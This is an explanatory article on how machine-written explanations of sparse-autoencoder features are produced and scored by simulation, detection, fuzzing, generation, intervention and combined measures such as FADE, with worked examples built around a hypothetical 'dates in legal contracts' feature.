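# Validating machine-written feature explanations by prediction and intervention rather than human understanding

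## What a machine-written feature explanation is

A machine-written feature explanation is a short text in which one language model describes what a small internal part of another neural network responds to or does. A typical example is "dates in legal contracts". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies neural networks by examining their internal computations, now produce millions of these texts. They grade most of them automatically, by having a language model read the text and try to predict how the part will behave. A text can get a good grade without anyone understanding it, and researchers disagree about the value of such grades.

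### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and the last layer uses its list to predict the next token. The numbers computed between the input and the prediction are the model's activations. A neuron is a single position in one of these lists, and its number goes up on some inputs and stays near zero on others.

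A neuron that tracks only one thing is fairly easy to label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the ideal case as a neuron whose value is high at the word "blue" and close to zero everywhere else, and which pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone changes it. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a person. The other obvious parts of a network don't help much either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and evidence that whole layers are too coarse a unit.

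So researchers look for better units than the ones the architecture supplies. The usual bet is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that is, to a weighted combination of many neurons, and that only a few such directions matter on any given token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find them. In the standard form, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) set out in *DECODE*, the SAE takes a list of activations $x$, computes a much longer list $f$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$:

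$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and the SAE learns the $W$s and $b$s. Training balances making the copy $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ against making most entries of $f$ zero. Each entry of $f$ is a feature. Its value on a token is how strongly the feature fires there, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the feature's direction. The features together make up the SAE's dictionary.

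Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, with separate features for DNA sequences, Hebrew text, nutrition statements and legal language.

Suppose a feature, a little more specific than Anthropic's legal one, fires on dates in legal contracts. It fires on "3 March 2019" in "This Lease is made on 3 March 2019 between the Landlord and the Tenant", but stays at zero on the word "Lease" and on the same date in a newspaper report about a flood. We know what this feature responds to because we invented it, but researchers with a real SAE never start with a description. Training leaves them with an index number, such as 48,211, and a column of weights, and they have to find the description.

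### One labelling run

They begin by collecting activating examples, which are passages of text that make the feature fire. The passages on which it fires most strongly are its top-activating examples. This takes a lot of text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran their models over 10 million tokens in stretches of 256 and recorded where each feature fired. Even so, 15% of the features never fired in the larger of the two dictionaries they used for Google's Gemma 2 9b, which had about 131,000 features per layer.

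Next, a language model called the explainer gets a selection of these passages with the firing tokens marked. EleutherAI, the research group behind that pipeline, marked them with double angle brackets in a 2024 version. In three of its sample passages, the brackets enclose "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which are all idioms or parts of idioms. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer, Llama 3.1 70b, forty snippets of 32 tokens per feature, along with how strongly the feature fired on each marked token. For the contract-date feature, the explainer would see forty snippets of leases, loan agreements and supply contracts, each with a marked date.

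*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) prompts a model with the ten sequences on which a feature fires most strongly and asks it to say, in a sentence or two, what concept or pattern the feature detects. Ideally, the answer is a clear label such as "dates in legal contracts", but real labels are often clumsier. For a feature that fires in passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues produced a label that starts "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

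An explanation depends heavily on which passages the explainer gets. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be specific but miss much of what else activates the feature, while labels based on examples from the whole range of strengths can become too broad to mean much. For instance, if the ten strongest examples for the contract-date feature all happen to come from property leases, an explainer could reasonably but wrongly label the feature "start dates of property leases".

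A grading step therefore follows. A language model called the scorer, which may be the same model as the explainer in a fresh session, receives the label and a new batch of passages, but no record of where the feature fired. The batch might contain a clause from a shipping contract, the newspaper report about the flood and a paragraph on pruning roses. The scorer predicts from the label alone which passages make the feature fire or, in some schemes, how strongly the feature fires on each token. The grade measures how well those predictions match the recorded activations. A scorer given the label "start dates of property leases" would probably miss the shipping contract, which would lower the label's grade.

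### Why people left the loop

A person can do every step of this by hand, and people used to, but there are now too many features. Kim and colleagues report that a typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features, and that studies that inspect features by hand usually cover about a hundred. Each SAE covers only one location in one model, so a whole model can have many more. EleutherAI counted 1.5 million features for GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. At five minutes per feature, explaining them all by hand would take 125,000 hours, or about sixty years of full-time work.

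Machine labelling is also cheap. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring those 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with an open Llama model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Most of the saving came from simpler ways of scoring.

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to write and grade labels for neurons in GPT-2. One label, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, was for a neuron that fires on references to movies and characters. According to OpenAI's announcement, which has the same title as the paper, GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons, and a little over 1,000 of the labels, about a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or better, where 1 would be a perfect match.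 Most scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than those people wrote. Researchers then applied the procedure to SAE features, including those of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and EleutherAI built Delphi, a cheaper open-source version. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still names OpenAI's system and Delphi as the two that dominate current practice.

The models that write the labels have changed more than the procedure has. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, uses GPT-4o-mini for its default labels and also carries some from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains models specifically to write explanations, using Neuronpedia's default labels as examples in the first stage. Kim and colleagues call automated explanation self-referential because language models both write the explanations and judge them, and an error that writer and judge share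 may never be found. Their own system has people check a selection of features.

### Features nobody has a word for

People may be unable to explain some neurons and features themselves, both because there are so many and because people may lack the concepts or words. OpenAI listed the második limitation in 2023, noting that a neuron might represent a single concept that "humans don't understand or have words for". The same concern applies to SAE features. *Could LLMs help generate new concepts in human language*, a LessWrong post, describes looking through GPT-2's features on Neuronpedia and finding many that seemed coherent in meaning but for which the writer could find no exact word in any language they spoke.

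That post describes the mild form of the problem, in which people lack a word for a concept but could still understand it. A paragraph of description might solve this, as might a new term, which *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) recommends. In the severe form, people could not understand the concept however well someone explained it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls these "alien concepts" and observes that the field rests on a conjecture that neural networks have few or none that are vital to their behaviour.

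It is a conjecture. The known cases of strange machine reasoning are, almost by definition, ones that people eventually figured out. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, where a person would add and carry. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect. A feature with no good label might represent a truly alien concept, or it might just be incoherent.

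Apart from any difference in price, machine grading is attractive because it can test explanations that people can't use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers can map and use a representation before anyone has translated it into a familiar human concept. If the contract-date feature fired only in contracts with a drafting pattern that no lawyer had noticed, an explainer might produce an odd phrase that let a scorer identify exactly those contracts, while a lawyer given the same phrase did no better than chance. The label would score well, but whether it explained anything would depend on the purpose of the explanation.

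### Three things to want from an explanation

A reader might want to know when the feature fires. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets the strictest standard, that the neuron should activate on every input that refers to the concept in the label and on no others. A neuron labeled "dates in legal contracts" should activate on every contract date and nothing else. Most scores in use test a looser version of this standard.

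Researchers also study how changing a feature affects the model's output, mainly through steering and ablation. Steering means raising or lowering the feature while the model runs, and ablation means setting it to zero or some neutral value. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* includes an intervention test that treats the label as a causal claim. If the model processes the concept through this neuron, changing the neuron should change what the model does with the concept.

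A label can describe exactly when a feature activates without explaining its effects. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops could signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it could help count sentences. Similarly, the contract-date feature might help the model work out when a notice period ends, or it might only make stiff legal phrasing more likely in the next line. The label "dates in legal contracts" fits both cases, so a person who relied on it to steer the feature would be guessing at the effect.

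Then there is comprehension, a person's grasp of the explanation, which the person shows by using it correctly in new cases without a machine's help. This is measurable. Barez and colleagues propose showing people an explanation, asking them to predict what the model will do on inputs they have not seen, and comparing their accuracy with that of people who had no explanation:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

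In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a 2026 research agenda, Barez sets a more demanding standard, under which a good explanation lets an expert, such as a doctor using a diagnostic system, notice that the model has made a mistake. Barez warns that a system built to maximise predictive accuracy could produce explanations that sound correct but don't help experts catch errors.

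Understanding a label isn't enough to validate it. "Dates in newspaper articles" is easy to understand and apply, but it is a false account of the contract-date feature. The open question is whether people also need to understand a label whose predictions have proved correct.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, or to achieve practical goals such as controlling it. The definition does not specify who must have that ability, so it leaves open whether correct predictions of activations and of the effects of interventions can validate an explanation that no person understands. If it is enough for language models to have the ability, then a label passes every test once it lets a pair of them predict both when a feature fires and what steering or ablating it does, and no human needs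 to understand it. If a person must have the ability, the same predictions show only that the two models can use the label.

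## How explanations are scored without asking whether anyone understands them

Researchers can score a feature's label by testing how well it helps a language model do a task, without requiring a person to read the label. Depending on the scoring scheme, the model uses the label to estimate how strongly the feature fires on each token, pick out passages that activate it, write new text that activates it, or recognise what happens to the output when someone turns the feature up. The same label can score 0.97 under one scheme and 0.19 under another, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which scheme produced it.

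### Simulation

Simulation, the scheme that OpenAI introduced in 2023, requires the most detailed predictions. The scorer reads the label and a passage and gives a number for every token, which is its estimate of how strongly the feature fires there. A program then computes the Pearson correlation between these estimates and the recorded activations. The correlation is 1 if one set of numbers is just a rescaled copy of the other, about 0 if they have nothing to do with each other, and negative if one tends to go up as the other goes down. OpenAI's released code pools the tokens from all the test passages. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes the result as

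$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

where $a_{st}$ is the true activation on token $t$ of passage $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the scorer's estimate, and the bars mark averages over all tokens.

Suppose the test has two short passages, "dated 3 March 2019 between the parties" from a contract and "Flooding on 3 March 2019 closed roads" from a newspaper, and each word or number counts as one token. The contract-date feature fires at 6, 8 and 9 on the three parts of the contract date and at 0 everywhere else. A scorer given the label "dates in legal contracts" might predict 10 for each part of the contract date and 0 for the other eleven tokens, for a correlation of 0.98. Given only "dates", it would also predict 10 for each part of the newspaper date, and the correlation would fall to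 0.59. Without the newspaper passage, the correlation for "dates" would also be 0.98.

The choice of test passages therefore matters a great deal. Most features fire so rarely that a modest random sample might not contain a single activating token. To deal with this, OpenAI used a "top-and-random" score, which mixes the passages that activate a neuron most strongly with randomly chosen ones. This guarantees some activity to predict, but the mix will seldom include near misses such as the newspaper date. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A scorer given the overly broad label "the word stop" could mark every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation.

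Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 metrics detect labels that are too specific or too general. In one test they deleted half of a concept's correct positive answers at random, which imitates a label that is too specific. In the other they added extra positives, which imitates one that is too general. A reliable metric's score should drop in both tests. Pearson correlation and four other metrics passed, but correlation failed when it was computed on the usual top-and-random sample, because of how that sample is chosen.

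*Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes how OpenAI also adjusted features to fit their labels. The company started with a random direction in the space of activations, had GPT-4 label it and predict its activity, and then adjusted the direction to match the predictions. Repeating this gave directions with an average score of 0.718, in a layer whose ordinary neurons averaged 0.147. A high score can therefore come from changing the feature to fit its label, as well as from finding a better label.

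### Detection

Paulo and colleagues argue that a label doesn't need to support fine-grained predictions. An SAE feature is at zero almost everywhere, so most of the variation in its activity is between firing and not firing. A good label should therefore let a reader separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. In their detection scheme, the scorer reads the label and five unmarked passages at a time, then answers 1 for each passage it expects to activate the feature and 0 for the rest. One example in their prompt uses a label about American football positions, specifically the tight end. The scorer should answer 1 for a snippet about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

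The usual score is balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of activating passages accepted} + \text{share of non-activating passages rejected}\big)$$

A test of the contract-date feature might use 50 activating passages and 50 random ones. If the scorer, given the label "dates in contracts", accepts 45 of the activating passages (0.90) and rejects 49 of the random ones (0.98), the label scores 0.94, the average of the two rates.

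Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating passages and the share of non-activating passages that a scorer labels correctly, so a scorer can't do well just by always choosing the larger group. In EleutherAI's first version, each feature had fifty activating passages and twenty random ones. A scorer that labeled every passage as activating would have been right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5, the same as random guessing.

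The label "dates" can get the same score on the same 100 passages. If four of the random passages contain a date, the scorer wrongly accepts them, but it also accepts a few passages with contract dates that it had missed before, for a total of 48 activating passages. Its accuracy is then 0.96 on the activating passages and 0.92 on the random ones, which again averages to 0.94. The narrow label "start dates of property leases" scores much lower. If only 15 of the activating passages come from leases, the scorer accepts those 15 and rejects all 50 random ones, for a score of 0.65.

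A test with harder negatives would separate the two leading labels. If 50 dated newspaper reports replaced the random passages, a scorer given the label "dates" might accept 48 of them, lowering that label's score to 0.50, while the score for "dates in contracts" would barely fall. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives can't show whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a particular context, because the token will rarely appear in them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a test much like the one above, with up to 50 activating and 50 random passages per feature. It also includes up to 50 passages in which the feature doesn't fire but another feature with a similar direction does. Two models from different companies, Qwen and Mistral, write labels and test each other's, so the writer and judge should be less likely to make the same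 mistake.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't account for how rare the feature is. Paulo and colleagues put activating examples at less than 0.01% of the relevant text for an SAE feature. Suppose that one passage in 10,000 activates the contract-date feature. A scorer that finds 90% of those passages and wrongly accepts 2% of all others will produce about 220 false positives for each true positive, yet the label will still score 0.94. A test with only 50 random passages also couldn't reliably distinguish a 2% false positive rate from 0.2%.

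Some versions use the scorer's confidence instead of its yes-or-no answer. The score is then the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen activating passage higher than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Random guessing again scores 0.5. AUROC has the advantage of not requiring a cut-off, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that it failed at least one of their two tests.

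### Fuzzing

A scorer can pass a detection test without knowing which tokens matter. Given the label "legal contracts", it would probably separate leases from gardening advice very well, although the feature ignores almost every word in a lease. Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the right tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and must say whether every marked token fits the label. If the label is "dates in legal contracts" and the passage is "This Lease is made on 3 March 2019 between the Landlord and the Tenant", the scorer should say yes if the date is marked and no if "Lease" and "between" are marked.

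EleutherAI's first version of fuzzing used seventy activating passages per feature, with the right tokens marked in fifty and the wrong ones in twenty. The tools that Chen examined put the false marks in passages where the feature doesn't activate. Chen found that a scorer can sometimes work out the answer from the number or position of the marks, without reading the label. Fuzzing is scored by balanced accuracy, or by AUROC in some papers.

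Fuzzing is poor at testing whether an explanation gives the right context. "Dates" would score about as well as "dates in legal contracts", because false marks chosen at random will seldom land on a date. Paulo and colleagues found an example in Gemma 2 9b, a feature that fires on phrases such as "is needed" in "This is needed because Magento". The label described verbs that connect a subject to further information, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing. The scorer could recognise the right verbs when they were marked, but almost any English passage contains such a verb, so it could not tell which passages activated the feature.

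### Surprisal and embedding

In two other schemes from the same paper, the scorer doesn't answer a question at all. Surprisal scoring uses a base language model, one trained only to continue text. Researchers measure how probable the model finds a passage after reading the label, and compare that with its probability after a filler description, "Various unrelated sentences". For a passage $x$, a label $z$ and the filler $\tilde z$, the value of the label is

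$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

If "dates in legal contracts" is a good label, it should make a clause from a lease less surprising to the model, but shouldn't do the same for a paragraph on pruning roses. The final score is the AUROC of these reductions in surprise, which measures how reliably they rank activating passages above the rest.

Embedding scoring is simpler still. A small model with 400 million parameters turns the label and each passage into lists of numbers, and a program checks whether passages that activate the feature are closer to the label than other passages are. This is essentially a search engine with the label as the query. Of these schemes, it relies least on a reader who understands the label.

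### How the schemes compare

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels under all five schemes, using 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages for each label. Separately, they asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted particular passages, on a four-point scale from "not related" to a full description of what activates the feature. They also calculated what each scheme would cost with 100 passages per feature, using Llama 70b as the scorer for all but embedding. Both correlations below are rank correlations, which compare how two measures order the labels.

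| Scheme | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1 | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | about $50 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 | not given |

The simulation price applies only if the scorer can rate all the tokens of a passage at once. This requires access to the scorer's internal probabilities, which the companies behind the best closed models didn't provide. Rating tokens one at a time costs $18,700.

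Fuzzing agrees best with simulation, very likely because both depend on picking out the right tokens. Detection, embedding and surprisal test whether the label picks out the right passages, and they agree with one another better than they agree with simulation. I wouldn't read the first column as a ranking of quality, and EleutherAI says it doesn't treat simulation as the truth. The human ratings are a more independent check, but a limited one, because the raters did roughly what the scorer does. They judged whether a label matched a passage and didn't have to use the label for anything else.

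Individual disagreements between scoring methods are more revealing than the averages. One label reads, in part, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters". It scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scorer only had to tell marked links from marked non-links, and 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which part of the link activates the feature. Another label, about words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages mentioned motion, but the scorer kept choosing the wrong words in them.

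In the same paper, the median machine-written label scored about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, against 0.51 for labels assigned to features at random. Labels written by a person scored 0.75 and 0.74. On simulation, the human labels did somewhat better, with a median of 0.36 against about 0.30 for the machine-written ones, although this comparison covered only 100 features.

Most current tools build on this work. Neuronpedia's server, according to Chen, still runs a modified copy of Delphi's predecessor, and SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses detection. Later tests have found problems with fuzzing in particular. When *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reworded labels without changing their meaning, stable differences between features accounted for 82% to 93% of the variation in detection scores, but only 24% to 27% of the variation in fuzzing scores. Paulo and colleagues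 held the wording fixed when they compared the schemes, so their correlations couldn't have revealed this difference.

### Generation

Every scheme so far starts with existing text. In generation scoring, a language model writes new text from the label, and researchers run it through the network to see whether the feature fires. The score depends on the feature's activation, so no language model has to decide whether a passage fits the label.

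*SAEExplainer* gives a simple version. A model reads the label and writes ten sentences meant to activate the feature strongly. A sentence counts as a success if the feature reaches more than half of its highest recorded activation somewhere in it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{t \in s_k} f(t) > \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\max}\Big]$$

Here $f(t)$ is the feature's activation on token $t$ of sentence $s_k$, and the bracket contributes 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

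This kind of scoring predates SAE labelling at scale. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023) prompts a model to write ten phrases similar to the explanation and ten unrelated ones. The score is the module's average response to the similar phrases minus its average response to the unrelated ones, in standard deviations. Atkinson and Feucht point out that the method works for anything that turns text into a number, including a small region of a person's brain in a scanner. The method recovered the correct description 88% of the time on artificial modules where that description was known.

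Generation favors labels that are too narrow, the opposite of detection's bias. Suppose a feature fires on dates in legal contracts. Given the label "dates", a model might write ten sentences about subjects such as birthdays, battles and train timetables, and perhaps two would make the feature fire. The label "dates in legal contracts" might score eight. But "start dates of property leases" could score ten, because every sentence would be about a lease and the feature does fire on leases. None of the sentences would cover the loan agreements and supply contracts that the label leaves out.

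A generated sentence can also fail to activate the feature because the label omits context the writing model needed. When EleutherAI tried generation on 300 labels for GPT-2 features, a significant fraction produced no activating sentences. EleutherAI acknowledges that the writing model may have been too weak, but we'd also expect this result from labels that were slightly too broad and still passed detection.

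Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, repair the bias toward narrow labels by generating two kinds of text. One set of prompts falls inside the label's stated scope and should activate the feature. The other set falls just outside it and should not. Their input score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, which stays low unless both are high:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2 \times \text{Act} \times \text{Bnd}}{\text{Act} + \text{Bnd}}$$

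Act is the share of inside prompts that activate the feature, and Bnd is the share of outside prompts that don't. If the explanation is "start dates of property leases", a natural outside prompt would be the start date of a supply contract, and the feature would fire on it. If Act is 1 and Bnd is 0.3, the input score is 0.46. The score depends on the model's ability to generate good near misses. EleutherAI considered a similar method in 2024 but thought models at the time were not good at writing text that almost contains a concept.

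### Intervention

A researcher who wants to know what a feature does has to change it and look at the output. OpenAI's 2023 work already included a scheme for this, ablation scoring. It starts like simulation, with the scorer estimating the neuron's activity from the label. Researchers then run the network with those estimates in place of the neuron's real activations and measure how far its predictions move. For comparison, they run it again with the neuron fixed at its average value. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

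$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

where $m(x)$ stands for the network's normal predictions on text $x$, $s(x)$ for the scorer's estimates and $\mu$ for the neuron's average. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two sets of predictions, averaged over tokens. If fixing the neuron at its average moves the predictions by 0.010 and using the estimates moves them by only 0.002, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means that the network runs just as well on the estimates as on the real thing.

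Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI mostly used correlation instead. Ablation scoring gives more weight to errors that have a larger effect on the network, but the label still describes only what the neuron responds to. A label could get a perfect score without describing what the neuron does to the output.

In intervention scoring, as Paulo and colleagues define it, explanations describe a feature's effect on the network's output. For each feature, they take forty passages that activate it and cut each one off at the first token where the feature fires. They give the explainer ten of these passages, along with the next tokens whose probability rises most when they amplify the feature. The explainer describes what the feature promotes, for example "numbers". The network continues each of the other thirty passages for up to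 eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified.

The scorer reads each piece of text followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the researchers record how probable it finds the label as the next words. The score is the average gain in log probability from the intervention:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_i\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_g\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

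where $z$ is the label, $i$ is text written with the feature amplified and $g$ is text written without it. If the label is "text", it will be about as probable after one as after the other, and the score will be close to zero.

If a feature is amplified too strongly, the network may repeat one word over and over, and any label that names that word will score very well. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the amplification until the network's predictions have shifted by a set amount, and compare features only at equal shifts. With this control, real SAE features scored higher than random directions, and real labels scored higher than shuffled ones. The scheme also picked up features that the other schemes miss. For example, one feature makes Gemma 2 9b produce words related to reputation, but no simple description of its inputs seems to work, and its detection score was 0.6.

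Liu and colleagues skip the generated text and look directly at which next tokens become more or less likely when they amplify a feature. A language model marks the tokens that match the label, and their output score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = \text{Coverage} - \text{Penalty}$$

Coverage is the share of the total increase that falls on tokens that match the explanation. Penalty counts matching tokens that the intervention suppressed. One example is a feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". "Affectionate words" is a good label for its effect. A broader label like "words that describe animals" would lose points because it also covers "fierce", which the feature suppresses.

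### FADE

Since every scheme misses something, an obvious response is to use several at once. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines four measures, called clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness.

Clarity is a form of generation scoring. A language model writes passages from the label, and a program compares how strongly the feature fires on them and on ordinary text:

$$\text{clarity} = \big|\,2 \times P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\big|$$

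Here $P(a_c > a_n)$ is the share of all pairs in which the written passage activates the feature more than the ordinary one. Clarity is 1 if the two groups separate perfectly and 0 if they mix completely. The absolute value accounts for neurons that represent a concept by lowering their activation instead of raising it.

To score responsiveness, a language model reads about 500 natural passages per feature, 50 from the top of the feature's activation range and the rest from lower down. It rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the labelled concept. The researchers discard the 1s and apply the clarity formula to the rest. This is sensible because the 1s are unreliable. GPT-4o mini, which they used for most of the work, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2, but on only 45% of those it rated 1.

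Purity uses the same ratings to measure whether the concept is always present when the feature fires strongly. It is calculated as average precision. A program ranks the passages from highest to lowest activation. At each passage that contains the concept, it computes the share of passages up to that point that contain it, and then it averages these shares. A feature that fires equally strongly on contract dates and on recipes would have low purity under the label "contract dates", even though contract dates do activate it.

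Faithfulness covers the output. The network continues 50 natural passages while the researchers set the feature to various strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a language model judges how many continuations express the concept. The score is the biggest improvement over having the feature at zero, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max\big(\max(R) - R_0,\; 0\big)}{1 - R_0}$$

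$R$ holds the share of continuations with the concept at each strength, and $R_0$ is the share with the feature at zero. If 2% of continuations mention contract dates when the feature is off and 21% do at the most effective strength, faithfulness is 0.19. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't detect features that suppress a concept, and that nobody checks whether the steered text still makes sense.

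The combination is useful because different faults lower different scores. One feature, labelled "belt", responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under your belt. Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural passages that fired the feature contained the word. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts writes about trousers rather than using the expression. Another feature reacted strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered both clarity and purity. A third feature's label correctly named its main concept, and only the low purity showed that the feature also responded to other things.

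The first of these patterns was common. When the researchers tested a thousand features from one layer of Gemma 2 2b's SAE, they found a cluster with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. These labels name roughly the right concept but don't specify what triggers the feature. This is somewhat surprising, because researchers adopted SAEs to address the problem that neurons respond to too many things. The SAE features had higher purity on average than the same model's neurons, but their average clarity was lower, 0.57 against 0.67. A more specific feature needs a more specific description, and the explainer often didn't supply one. Going from 16,000 features to 65,000 lowered clarity further, to 0.46.

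The low scores are partly due to the labelling process. Neuronpedia's labels for the 16,000-feature SAE averaged 0.43 on clarity, and Puri and colleagues raised that to 0.57, mainly with better prompts and cleaner text. Stronger explainer models also helped, with clarity rising from 0.39 for the smallest Llama model they tried to 0.61 for GPT-4o. Faithfulness rose from 0.10 to 0.17 between the same two models, but the new labels scored no higher on faithfulness than Neuronpedia's.

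Puri and colleagues also looked at labels for Llama 3.1 8b from an explainer that other researchers had trained on descriptions with high simulation scores. Many of these labels had high simulation scores but low purity. Among the tenth with the highest simulation scores, clarity and responsiveness were only marginally better than average, and purity was worse. Puri and colleagues' own labels for the same features had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. I think this is the paper's best argument for using several measures, because training on one score had improved that score without making the labels more accurate overall.

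### Which errors each scheme punishes

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the main trade-off. Labels that are slightly too narrow can still score well on generation, because everything the model writes from them will still activate the feature. Labels that are slightly too broad can still score well on detection, fuzzing, responsiveness and purity, because they still cover all the activating examples.

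Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy neuron that fires on pets to show that neither recall nor precision alone can identify the right label. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of activating pictures that the label covers, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of covered pictures that activate the neuron, is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat". A metric that combines the two, such as the number of pictures in both the covered and activating groups divided by the number in either, singles out "pet".

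Boggust and colleagues liken detection to recall, while Paulo and colleagues say it measures both recall and precision. The difference comes from the negatives, the passages where the feature doesn't activate. Detection tests precision in principle, because the scorer has to reject these passages. But when they are chosen at random, as the table assumes, even a label that is too broad will rarely match any of them.

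| Scheme | Errors it punishes most | Errors it tends to let through |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Missing activating tokens, or picking the wrong ones | Broad labels, if the test has few near misses |
| Detection | Narrow labels that miss activating passages | Slightly broad labels; right passage but wrong token |
| Fuzzing | Naming the wrong tokens | Leaving out the context those tokens need |
| Surprisal and embedding | Labels on the wrong topic | Right topic but wrong trigger |
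| Generation | Broad or vague labels | Slightly narrow labels |
| Intervention | Wrong account of the effect on the output | Wrong account of what makes the feature fire |

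## The case that correct prediction and control are enough

No scoring scheme catches every error, but a label could do well under all of them. Suppose that "dates in legal contracts" lets a scorer predict where the feature fires, even in awkward cases, and that a second text lets it predict what happens when someone amplifies or ablates the feature. On one view, those two texts need no further validation, because each is a hypothesis about the network and a hypothesis should be judged only by whether its predictions are correct. It doesn't matter, on this view, whether a person or a machine derives the predictions.

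### Explanation without a listener

The idea is much older than language models. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), Carl Hempel separated two senses of "explain". In the everyday sense, explaining something to people means making them understand it, so the same account can be an explanation for one person and not for another. Hempel recalls a newspaper story about a man whose house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television stood under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. Hearing this was enough for the man. Someone who had never heard of thermostats would have needed to be told more, but the cause of the cold would have been the same.

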